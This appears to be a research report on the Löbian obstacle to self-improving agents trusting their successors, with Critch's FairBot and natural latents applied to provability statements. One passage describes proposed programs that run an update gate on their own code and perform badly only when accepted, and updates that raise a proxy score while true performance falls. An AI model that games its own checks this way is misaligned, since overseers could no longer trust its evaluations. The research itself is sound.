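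The weaker theories also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts the heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones after each cut. For each particular height of hydra, PA proves that the player eventually wins, whatever order the heads are cut in. PA does not prove that this holds for every height, but PA₁ does. A successor that uses PA would therefore be worse at mathematics than its parent, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

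Some such chains, however, never end. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) notes that there are infinite sequences of consistent theories in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. A program can even generate such a sequence for 1-consistency, which means roughly that a theory never proves that a computation halts when it runs forever. For 2-consistency, which also excludes false theorems of the form "there is an x such that for every y ...", no program can generate one if the theories are reasonably strong. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) gives a closely related result under the name Σ₂-soundness. For soundness about a certain class of statements concerning sets of numbers, *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) shows that no such infinite sequence of sound theories exists, whether or not a program could generate it.

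These results are about theories, and applying them to agents is this report's own step. An agent that accepts the whole soundness schema for its successor's theory also accepts that this theory is 2-consistent. Suppose a program specified an endless line of agents, each of which accepted the schema for the next one's theory. By the 2025 result, the theories could not all be 2-consistent, so at least one of them would have a false theorem.

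### Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's ways round it

Their first construction numbers the theories upwards, so that T₀ includes the soundness schema for T₁, T₁ includes the schema for T₂, and so on forever. No agent has to accept its own theory, and no theory is meant to be weaker than the one before. In this plain form, the series is inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ proves that this works. Since T₀ also includes the schema for T₁, it proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything.

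Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent this by adding a condition to the schema at each step n, which is that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than PA. For any particular n, a finite computation shows that the condition holds, so each agent can approve the next. But proving that it holds for every n would prove that ZF is consistent, which these theories cannot do. Raising all the indices by one is therefore no longer safe, and the series is consistent as long as ZF is.

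However, T₀ proves that if the condition held for every n, the old argument would work and T₀ would be inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, T₀ then proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that the first agent comes to believe ZF is inconsistent. Almost no mathematician believes this. A different condition might lead to a less embarrassing falsehood, but by the argument above, every infinite sequence of this kind that a program can specify will contain some falsehood.

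The second construction, parametric polymorphism, avoids false theorems by making trust conditional. It adds a symbol, κ, to the language to stand for an unspecified whole number. The new theory has the axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves some statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that, if κ is positive, the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The number of steps goes down by one, but both agents use the same theory.

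This theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ stands for 0, the new axiom is trivially true. If all the theorems are true when κ stands for 0, the axiom is true when κ stands for 1, because it only carries those theorems over with κ lowered by one. The same argument leads from 1 to 2, and so on.

The builders know this, but the agent cannot even prove that κ is positive. It is hard to say what κ would mean to the agent, or what it would be like for a reasoner to believe this theory rather than just use it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore claimed only to have shown that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, and said they had only partly addressed the puzzles of rational coherence behind it. They also left open the problem of agents that reason with probabilities.

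### Acting on something other than a proof

One might change the rule about which proofs permit an action instead of strengthening the theory. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. Its assistant, which uses the same theory, reports that it has proved A. The machine cannot infer A from this report, so it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. The same problem can arise without an assistant. The machine may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A is so astronomically long that the machine could never write it out.

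The designers can handle both cases with a simple change to the rule, letting the machine act on □A as well as on A. Weaver then gives two cases that this change does not cover. The machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. Or the condition for acting might be that A(n) holds for every n, and the machine might prove that each A(n) is provable but be unable to prove the general statement. The hydra game is an example, since PA proves that each case is provable.

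No consistent theory T that contains PA can always close this second gap. To show this, Weaver lets A(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T proves, by cases, that every A(n) is provable. If n does not code such a proof, a mechanical check proves A(n). If n does code one, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T could then conclude that every A(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

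A more permissive rule can allow every action, including unsafe ones. Suppose the designers try to allow proofs about proofs to any depth by defining an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. By this definition, if T proves that an action is acceptable, then it is acceptable. T can prove that implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the action is acceptable. The same argument applies to every action.

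Weaver's own solution introduces a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. One axiom lets the machine infer "A is assertible" from A, but no axiom allows the reverse. He also gives up the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so the machine does not assume that every sentence either is or is not assertible. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible, so a machine that may act on assertible sentences can rely on its assistant. The machine can also conclude from "A or □A" that A is assertible, because each half implies it. Weaver proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or assertibly assertible, or so on to any finite depth.

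This seems to be a better answer for assistants than for successors. The following point is original. Suppose a successor acts because it has proved "A is assertible". By Weaver's theorem, its parent can then conclude that "A is assertible" is assertible, which is one layer further from A. The parent's rule must therefore allow one more layer than the successor's, and a descending chain begins again, although this time the theory stays the same.

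### Does it help to limit the length of proofs?

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real agent has to stop searching at some point, and fixing a limit in advance does make a difference. For any one sentence P and any one limit, PA proves that if P has a proof within the limit, then P is true. The proof consists of checking the finite list of possible proofs. If one of them proves P, then P is a theorem, and if none does, the claim holds trivially. But the Vingean principle was supposed to make it unnecessary to work through everything a successor could prove, so a useful argument would have to be general.

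Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows a little faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose a theory proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof follows the eleven lines above, but with a length attached to every □. Joining two proofs adds a fixed number of characters. A proof that another proof exists is longer than the original by an amount that depends on the coding, and Critch expects its length to be roughly proportional to the original's for practical theorem-provers. Writing down the number k takes about log k characters, which explains the lower limit on f. All these added lengths grow more slowly than the allowance f(k), so the argument fits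 within it when k is large enough.

Critch's main application is a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large. This is because if there is a short proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which satisfies the condition of the bounded theorem. One might expect both searches to fail, since each program's cooperation depends on the other's, and Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument. *Formalization,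 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since confirmed the result in the proof-checking program Lean.

FairBot benefits from the theorem because its own code makes the soundness instance true. The code of the agent in the chemical plant can't do the same for statements about the tank. The agent wants to know that proofs about the temperature are reliable before it has seen them. If it could prove in general that such proofs of limited length are reliable, it could already prove the statements about the temperature, except those with small k.

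### Can an agent do without one of the three properties?

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies the theorem to logics of knowledge and belief, in which □P means "the agent knows P" or "the agent believes P". In the standard logic of knowledge, S5, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it. S5 satisfies all three properties used in the proof. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and since S5 takes every soundness instance as an axiom, the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones. Ahrenbach shows that Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, and the standard logic of belief, KD45, fail in similar ways. KD45 requires only that beliefs be consistent, but that requirement is enough to cause the failure, by the same reasoning that derives Gödel's theorem from Löb's.

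Ahrenbach's remedy is to give up positive introspection, so that an agent may believe P without believing that it believes P. He replaces it with the weaker requirement that an agent who believes P must not also believe that it doesn't know P. Without positive introspection, line 5 of the proof is unavailable, and Ahrenbach gives a small model in which Löb's theorem fails for belief.

For knowledge, this is not enough. Ahrenbach keeps necessitation and the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and he insists that realistic agents can form self-referential sentences. Consider the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it. We have now proved the sentence itself, so by necessitation the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. Philosophers call this the knower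 paradox. It does not use positive introspection, so an agent that accepts every soundness instance for its own knowledge is inconsistent with or without that property.

An agent that acts on proofs in PA cannot give up positive introspection, as Ahrenbach does, because positive introspection for provability is a theorem of PA. To give it up, the agent would have to act on something other than proof.

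### Does the obstacle matter for real programs?

Some researchers experienced in software verification doubt that any of this will matter in practice. Engineers regularly prove that particular programs behave well, even though no program can decide, for every other program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. They do this by writing programs that are easy to verify. For example, they can group a system's possible states into a finite number of classes, list every possible transition between classes, and check the resulting finite diagram. A self-modifying agent could likewise restrict itself to changes that come with a proof of safety. It would miss some improvements that are safe but can't be proved safe, though this loss seems small. The critics also point out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem.

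Defenders reply that the problem starts with requiring a proof for each change. The agent's designers find it obvious that the agent is safe, because it only makes changes that it has proved to be safe, but the agent cannot apply that reasoning to its successor. This Löbian obstacle arises even in the simplest change, from an agent to a copy of itself, so it does not depend on strange programs that no method could classify. A proof about each line of code may suffice for the first successor, but the millionth will use designs that nobody has yet thought of. Trust in it has to rest on a general argument that each agent in the line builds only safe successors.

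*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives the current form of the argument about undecidability, which shows how the two issues differ. They consider an automatic gate that must accept or reject every update an agent proposes for itself, and prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept exactly the improvements. A proposed program can run the gate on its own code, then perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate does not help. The guarantees return if the gate judges programs only by a score it can compute within a fixed budget and considers a limited number of proposals. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates that each raise this score while true performance falls.

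A gate that only has to be safe can escape their theorem by rejecting everything it cannot confirm is safe. The same strategy does not escape Löb's theorem, because the gate will also reject a copy of itself.

The critics' point about people is harder to answer. Defenders grant that ordinary human reasoning doesn't meet the obstacle, but doubt that it is reliable enough to approve a billion changes to one's own mind without a serious mistake. They also say that nobody has formally explained how a reasoner can justifiably believe that its decisions are good because its beliefs are accurate. In the discussion after the 2013 announcement, one commenter objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one would probably be wasted. Yudkowsky answered that a precise model is useful even if wrong, because people can then say exactly what it lacks.

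More recent work on self-improving systems tends to accept the obstacle and require a weaker form of trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this obstacle as one of two formal obstacles to recursive self-improvement. Its construction requires only that the system trust its successor approximately and for a limited period, without exact self-verification.

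## What do the natural latent conditions say about facts that can be proved?

The agent in the chemical plant doesn't know what its successor will prove, although the successor's code and the rules of PA may already determine this. To describe this uncertainty with natural latents, we need random variables that stand for mathematical statements, and a probability distribution over them. The standard kind of distribution gives every provable statement probability 1. The natural latent conditions still hold for variables with no uncertainty, but they hold whatever the variables are about.

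### Probabilities for sentences

A coherent distribution over sentences assigns each sentence of a formal language a probability between 0 and 1. The idea comes from the logician Haim Gaifman, who developed it in the 1960s, beginning with Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives three rules for it:

- A sentence that is true by logic alone, such as "A or not A", has probability 1.
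- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- For any A and B, the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

For a reasoner who accepts PA, each axiom of PA also has probability 1, so every theorem does too. Suppose a proof of B uses certain axioms, and let A be those axioms joined with "and". A has probability 1, and "A and not B" has probability 0 because it is a contradiction. By the third rule, "A and B" has probability 1, and B is at least as probable. If PA refutes B, then it proves "not B", so B has probability 0. In both cases the truth-value of B has zero entropy.

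The same holds for the output of any known program that eventually stops. The program runs for finitely many steps, which PA can check one by one, so PA proves the correct output and refutes every other answer. The entropy is zero even if the run takes longer than the age of the universe. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

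The usual argument for obeying the probability axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing how strict a standard this argument sets. To guarantee a customer's loss, a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the customer doesn't. For example, if you haven't computed a digit and give even odds on whether it is odd or even, a bookmaker who has computed it can charge you 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on the wrong answer.

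No program can meet this standard. Suppose a program printed a probability for every sentence as a fraction, and let R be a sentence that amounts to "the program gives this sentence a probability below one half". If it does, PA can prove R by checking the run, so R should have probability 1. If it doesn't, PA can refute R in the same way, so R should have probability 0.

### Only constants are redundant, and everything mediates

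Let the observables X₁ and X₂ be the outputs of two known programs that both eventually stop. The following derivation is original, but it uses only Wentworth and Lorell's definitions and the zero-entropy result.

A latent L is redundant to within ε only if H(L|X₁) ≤ ε. Because X₁ has only one possible value, learning it reveals nothing about L, so H(L|X₁) = H(L). Redundancy therefore requires H(L) ≤ ε, which makes L constant when ε = 0 and nearly constant when ε is small.

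For L to mediate, I(X₁;X₂|L) must be small. This quantity can't exceed H(X₁), which is zero because X₁ is constant, so every variable mediates perfectly, including tomorrow's weather. Wentworth and Lorell note when they introduce their diagrams that if all the variables are independent, their distribution satisfies every diagram over them. This applies here because a constant is independent of everything.

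A natural latent over X₁ and X₂ therefore always exists, and it is always a constant. The theorems still hold, but Alice can now guarantee translation only for a latent that carries no information.

Adding provable facts to ordinary observations doesn't change how natural a latent is. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two chunks of gas, and we attach to each a printout of the first million theorems of PA. The printout is a constant, and conditioning on a constant changes no entropy, so all mediation and redundancy errors stay the same and temperature is exactly as natural a latent as before.

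### Two programs and one digit

People who compute pi to record lengths use two programs because they don't know the digits in advance. According to Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, a list of record computations of mathematical constants, a result counts as a record only after a check, usually a second computation with a different, independent formula. The main computation in Numberworld's *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* took 94 days, and its base-16 digits matched those from the BBP formula, which can produce base-16 digits at a chosen position without producing all the earlier ones.

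The following example is original. Program A computes the base-16 digits of pi up to position 10²⁴ and prints whether the last one is even or odd. Program B uses the BBP formula to compute the digit at that position directly, and also prints whether it is even or odd. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports a record of 314 trillion decimal digits, and this position is billions of times further out. Dana has read proofs that both programs' formulas give pi, but has run neither program. She gives probability 1/2 to both printing "even", 1/2 to both printing "odd", and 0 to their disagreeing.

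| Quantity, in bits | Dana | Logically omniscient reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each output | 1 | 0 |
| Information the outputs share | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy of the natural latent | 1 | 0 |
| Mediation error of a constant | 1 | 0 |
| Mediation error of an unrelated coin toss | 1 | 0 |

For Dana, the parity of the digit is an exact natural latent. She can read it off either output, and once she knows it, neither output gives her any more information about the other. The constant and the coin toss fail the conditions for her because neither accounts for the bit that the outputs share. For the omniscient reasoner, all three are perfect mediators. If program B computed a digit at a different position, Dana's shared bit would disappear, but the omniscient reasoner's column would stay the same. For the omniscient reasoner, then, the conditions cannot distinguish two programs that answer the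 same question from two that answer unrelated ones.

Real computers make mistakes, which adds some empirical uncertainty. Suppose each machine independently has a 1% chance of printing the wrong parity because of a hardware fault. For Dana, the true parity still mediates perfectly between the outputs, with a redundancy error of about 0.08 bits for each, and the outputs share about 0.86 bits of information. If they agree, she can be 99.99% sure of the answer. The omniscient reasoner is also slightly uncertain about each output, but for the omniscient reasoner the outputs share no information, because the only uncertainty is about two independent faults. A software bug would be different, since the omniscient reasoner could deduce its effects from the code.

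The theorems apply to Dana's probabilities for the two outputs, since these obey the probability axioms when we consider only those outputs. But her probabilities can't be part of any coherent distribution that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of PA, because PA refutes one of the two answers and Dana gives it probability 1/2. The theory also doesn't explain why she should hold those probabilities or how they should change as she thinks.

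### Two copies of one agent

In 2020, Wentworth proposed an approach to decision theory that starts from abstraction. He considered two agents that run the same source code in the same environment. The outcome depends on both choices, and each agent knows the whole setup. According to functional decision theory, each should act as if it were choosing for both, which means cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

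Wentworth hoped to reach a similar conclusion by asking when we can validly describe running code as an agent. Such a description keeps the fact that the code's output maximises some objective and discards the loops, function calls and arithmetic. He counts the description as valid if the discarded details of separate components are independent once we know the high-level facts. Astronomers can treat distant stars as points because, given each star's mass, momentum and position, the churning inside one star provides almost no information about the churning inside another. Two copies of one program fail this test because their inner workings match, so the details discarded from one copy still carry information about the other. Wentworth concluded that we should abstract both copies together.

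Whether a box around one copy leaks depends on what the observer knows about the code. Wentworth treats the structure of the code as a variable, and compares the copies to two organisms of the same species, where the genome of one carries information about the genome of the other. Suppose an observer knows that both copies run the same program, but thinks it is equally likely to be any of eight programs with the same objective. The code of one copy then carries 3 bits of information about the code of the other, so describing them as separate agents has a mediation error of 3 bits. The agents in Wentworth's problem know the code, so for them its structure is a constant, the error is zero, and the box doesn't leak.

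Wentworth's reply to a commenter supports this reading. The commenter asked whether calculations about the sun would become invalid if two distant stars happened to be identical. Wentworth said that a chance match would not invalidate them, just as two independent dice can land the same way. An abstraction breaks down when the details are systematically correlated given the information we have, and for an agent that has all the code, no such correlation remains.

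The agents' choices raise the same problem as Dana's digit. An agent that knows the code but hasn't worked out what the code does may be unsure whether it will cooperate, yet sure that its copy will do the same. The two choices then share one bit of information, and the decision depends on this correlation. In an omniscient distribution, the code already settles both choices, so they no longer share that bit.

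Wentworth himself questioned why the agents should care about correlations between their inner workings, since only their choices affect the outcome. He suggested treating the choices as unknown to the agents, so that the known match between their inner workings would be evidence of a match between their choices, but he called this hand-wavy. He wanted to avoid explicitly bringing in logical uncertainty until much later, even if it was a correct way to think about the problem. He thought it might be possible instead to throw away information about what the agent does and replace it with other information, but he had not worked out how.

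A version of that idea can be made to work, using another original construction. An omniscient agent can recover its choice from its code, so it must forget part of the code as well as the choice. Following the method from the 2019 dice puzzle, the agent randomly draws a program that makes the opposite choice, lists it with its own program, and then remembers only that its own program is one of the two. If it weights the programs correctly, the list carries no information about its choice, and because its copy runs the same program, their choices again share up to one bit. All the uncertainty is now about which program is running, and none of it is logical. But someone has to supply the probabilities for drawing the other program, and the agent must already know what its own program does to make the list. The construction may suit an idealised theory of choice, but it doesn't describe a reasoner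 that is still working out what its program does.

Wentworth also worried about agents that come to behave alike without sharing any structure, as in convergent evolution. He deferred to Demski, who had argued that decision theory should cover agents whose behaviour is correlated for a reason, whether or not their code is the same. Programs A and B are a simple case. Their outputs would agree even if their programmers had no contact, because both formulas give pi, so a test for matching code would miss the connection.

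### Is abstraction already a method for logical uncertainty?

A commenter on the 2020 proposal argued that Wentworth could not avoid logical uncertainty, because abstraction is already a way of handling it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein in which a logically uncertain reasoner can reason as if it knew a program but not its output. Their example is a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of several chutes. The design and the laws of physics determine which chute the ball falls into, but the result is too hard to calculate. A method for handling logical uncertainty would take the design and assign a probability to each chute with a reasonable amount of computation. The commenter pointed out that a predictor using a simplified folk physics already assigns probabilities this way.

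Wentworth replied that, in the many real uses of abstraction he had considered, it mainly serves situations like those in statistical mechanics, where we have only a high-level summary of a system with many hidden details. For example, someone who hears that there is a tree over there doesn't know its species, its size or which way its branches point. When Wentworth runs a Python script, he doesn't know what the transistors do, because he doesn't know the chip's design. He granted that for some people this might be a question of logical uncertainty.

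The commenter then proposed that the two cases differ only in their history. You are doing something like statistical mechanics if you never had the low-level information, and you could call it logical uncertainty if you had the information and threw it away, but the model and its benefits are the same. Wentworth disagreed that anyone throws away contradictory information, since an abstraction is meant to be right only about certain questions.

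The commenter seems right about practice. A chip designer and a novice can use the same simple model of a Python script, the designer to avoid a long calculation and the novice for lack of information. But entropy measures only the novice's benefit. Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so by Shannon's measure the full design of the Rube Goldberg machine is always at least as useful as a rough sketch. With five chutes, the design leaves an omniscient reasoner with 0 bits of uncertainty, while a folk model in which the chutes are equally likely leaves 2.3 bits. A person who can't finish the calculation may still do better with the folk model, and the theory of natural latents has no quantity that measures this advantage.

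### Sentences that PA does not settle

The zero-entropy result covers only what PA can prove or refute. A coherent distribution that accepts PA amounts to a probability distribution over models of PA, by a theorem that Yuan attributes to Gaifman. A model of PA is a mathematical structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. One model contains just the ordinary whole numbers, and others also contain numbers larger than all of those. Theorems are true in every model, but a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes is true in some and false in others.

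PA doesn't settle, for example, the general claim that the player wins the hydra game at every height. If we toss a fair coin to choose between a model of PA in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, we get a coherent distribution that gives the claim probability 1/2, and so 1 bit of entropy. Two sentences that PA proves equivalent but doesn't settle can share that bit, and their common truth-value is then a natural latent that isn't a constant. The entropy can also be zero, since a coherent distribution can put all its probability on a single model. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a logical inductor assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to every sentence that the underlying theory leaves undecided.

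A stricter definition closes this gap. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, add a fourth rule: the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. For each height, PA proves that the player wins there, so the probability of an exception in any finite list of heights is 0. By the fourth rule, the probability that any exception exists is also 0, and the general claim has probability 1 although PA can't prove it. In their framework all possible worlds share the same ordinary numbers, so every sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 0 or 1.

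The natural latent conditions therefore apply to undecided arithmetic only under the weaker definition, which allows a reasoner to be certain of every instance of a claim and still doubt the claim itself. The undecided sentences include some of the soundness instances that a proof-based agent needs, such as □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

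## What do they say when the variables are statements about provability?

To apply the natural latent conditions to trust in proofs, we need a coherent distribution that is uncertain about what PA leaves undecided. Gaifman and Snir's definition does not provide one, because it gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, add that no formula of arithmetic can define a distribution that does this. Otherwise "has probability 1" would define truth for sentences of arithmetic, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define it. They trace the problem to the assumption that every possible world contains only the ordinary whole numbers. Their alternative rules depend on what PA proves, and formulas of arithmetic can define some of the resulting distributions, although no program can compute them.

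One way to build such a distribution is to go down a list of all sentences, marking each one true if PA and the earlier marks together prove it, false if they refute it, and by a fair coin toss otherwise. Every sentence that PA does not refute then has some chance of being marked true. These choices form a branching tree, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the probabilities on such a tree to come from a distribution over sentences.

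The two examples that follow, and the conclusions drawn from them about natural latents, are original.

### Two soundness instances with one truth-value

Let X₁ be the truth-value of □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and let X₂ be the truth-value of □(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5. Both are soundness instances for sentences that PA refutes. PA proves that both are equivalent to its own consistency, in these steps:

1. PA proves that 0 = 1 is false. An implication with a false conclusion is true exactly when its premise is false, so the first instance is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1). This is the usual way to express in PA that PA is consistent.
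2. PA also proves that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, so the second instance is equivalent to ¬□(2 + 2 = 5).
3. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5 implies 0 = 1 (take 4 from each side) and that 0 = 1 implies 2 + 2 = 5 (add 4 to each side).
4. By necessitation, PA proves that both of these implications are provable.
5. By distribution, PA proves □(2 + 2 = 5) → □(0 = 1), and the reverse.
6. Therefore ¬□(2 + 2 = 5) is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), and both instances are equivalent to the consistency of PA.

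The same argument works for any other sentence that PA refutes, as Weaver notes in passing.

Let C be the truth-value of "PA is consistent". In a coherent distribution, X₁, X₂ and C always have the same value, because PA proves them equivalent. So H(C|X₁) = H(C|X₂) = 0 and I(X₁;X₂|C) = 0, which makes C an exact natural latent over the two instances. If consistency has probability 0.9, the entropy of C is about 0.47 bits.

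Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then applies. Suppose Bob uses a much richer latent, such as a complete description of which model of PA he is in, to explain why the two instances agree. If he gives the instances the same probabilities as Alice does, his latent must determine C.

The result depends on which instances we choose. If we add a third observable, the truth-value of □(1 + 1 = 2) → 1 + 1 = 2, the natural latent disappears. The new instance is a theorem, so its truth-value is constant, and any latent determined by it must also be constant. A constant latent does not account for the information that X₁ and X₂ share.

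### A pair with no natural latent

Now let the two observables be C and Y, where Y is the truth-value of the soundness instance for "PA is inconsistent", □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). In words, if PA proves that it is inconsistent, then it is inconsistent.

| C: PA is consistent | Y: soundness instance for "PA is inconsistent" | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | PA is consistent and does not prove that it is inconsistent |
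| True | False | PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent |
| False | True | PA is inconsistent |
| False | False | Impossible |

The last case is impossible because an implication is false only when its conclusion is false. If Y is false, then □(0 = 1) is false, so PA is consistent.

PA cannot rule out any of the other three cases. The first actually holds if PA proves only truths about the ordinary numbers. The third is possible because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove its own consistency, so we can add "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom without creating a contradiction. For the second, we apply the same theorem to PA with its consistency as an extra axiom. This larger theory does not prove its own consistency either, so we can add the statement that it is inconsistent. That statement is true exactly when PA refutes the extra axiom, which means that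 PA proves its own inconsistency.

A redundant latent must be a function of C and also a function of Y, so f(C) = g(Y) with probability 1 for some f and g. C and Y are never both false. Suppose the other three cases all have positive probability. Then f(true) = g(true) because both can be true, f(true) = g(false) because Y alone can be false, and f(false) = g(true) because C alone can be false. All four values are therefore equal, and the latent is a constant. A constant mediates only if C and Y are independent, and they are not, since each can be false but not both at once. So no exact natural latent exists.

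If each case has probability 1/3, C and Y each have about 0.918 bits of entropy, and the pair has log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Their mutual information is 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about 0.25 bits.

Peter Gács and János Körner studied this situation in information theory in the 1970s. They asked at what rate two people, each observing one of two correlated sources, could extract identical random bits. According to *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023), the rate is zero unless the possible pairs of values fall into separate blocks. It equals the mutual information only if the sources are independent within each block, which is also the condition for an exact natural latent. In the first example, X₁ and X₂ have two blocks, one where both are true and one where both are false. In the second example, C and Y have a quarter of a bit of mutual information, but the two people can extract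 no identical bits because the three possible cases form a single block.

*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out that a link between blocks has this effect however improbable the link is. The approximate conditions therefore matter here too. If each case has probability 1/3, neither obvious candidate does well. A constant has a mediation error of 0.25 bits, which is all the information that C and Y share. C itself mediates perfectly, but knowing only Y leaves about 0.67 bits of uncertainty about C.

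If a reasoner instead gives the first case 98% and each of the others 1%, C and Y share only about 0.00015 bits, and a constant is nearly a natural latent because there is almost nothing to explain. For C to be an informative and good approximate natural latent, the first case has to be improbable. If it has probability 0.1% and the other two split the rest equally, C's redundancy error falls to about 0.01 bits, and C and Y share about 0.99 bits. But a reasoner with these probabilities is almost certain that PA either is inconsistent or proves its own inconsistency.

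### The same numbers from a die

The first example works for any probability of consistency. A reasoner who is 99% sure that PA is consistent and one who is 99% sure that it is inconsistent both have C as an exact natural latent, with zero error and an entropy of about 0.08 bits. Only the first reasoner has any reason to rely on PA. The conditions show that anyone who accepts one of these soundness instances should accept the other, but not whether to accept either.

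In the second example, consistency has probability 2/3 when the three cases are equally likely. If the reasoner learns that Y is true, the second case is ruled out and the probability of consistency falls to 1/2. Accepting one soundness instance therefore makes another less credible, and this happens whenever all three cases have nonzero probability. Mutual information does not measure the direction of this effect. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false" on Y, learning that Y is "true" would make consistency certain, but the mutual information between C and Y would still be 0.25 bits.

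An ordinary die can produce the same distribution. Let C be false when the die lands on 1 or 2, and let Y be false when it lands on 3 or 4. Each of the three possible cases again has probability 1/3, and C and Y are never false together. Any latent for the soundness instances has a counterpart for the die with exactly the same errors. Similarly, a biased coin and two witnesses who always report it correctly can produce the distribution in the first example.

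This holds in general because entropies depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. Renaming the outcomes doesn't change those probabilities, as long as different outcomes keep different names. This is desirable for translating concepts, since Alice and Bob may have different names for everything.

Whether temperature can be translated into Bob's concepts depends only on the joint distribution, so renaming the outcomes doesn't change the answer, and it doesn't matter that the conditions also don't reveal that temperature has anything to do with heat. The question of whether an agent may rely on PA's proofs is different, because it doesn't apply to the die, which has no proofs to rely on.

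The doubt in these distributions also differs from the doubt an agent would have about a successor. If PA is inconsistent, no coherent distribution accepts its axioms, since a contradiction would need probability 1. If PA is consistent, a coherent reasoner that accepts its axioms is certain, for each particular number, that no successor will find a proof of 0 = 1 with that code, since PA can check each number. The reasoner can still doubt the general statement that no number codes such a proof, but that statement fails only in models where the "proof" has a code larger than every ordinary number.

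According to the survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that the usual consistency formula is stronger than the original claim that no sequence of formulas derives a contradiction, because the formula also covers these oversized codes, which correspond to no actual sequence. He argues that PA can formalise a proof of the original claim. If he is right, Gödel's theorem rules out less than people usually suppose, but PA still does not prove the formula that appears in the soundness instance.

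### Three formulas with the same theorems

Whether Löb's theorem applies to a formula depends on how the formula expresses provability, as well as on which sentences it is true of. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is true, and whether it is provable. Georg Kreisel soon showed that different ways of expressing provability give opposite answers, as the encyclopedia entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* recounts. In 1955 Löb proved that all such sentences are provable if the formula expressing provability has the three properties used in his proof.

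Andrzej Mostowski gave a simple example of a formula that lacks at least one of the three. A slightly adapted version counts P as provable if some number codes a proof of P and does not code a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the second clause excludes nothing, so the formula is true of exactly the theorems of PA. But PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense, because no number both codes a proof of 0 = 1 and does not code one.

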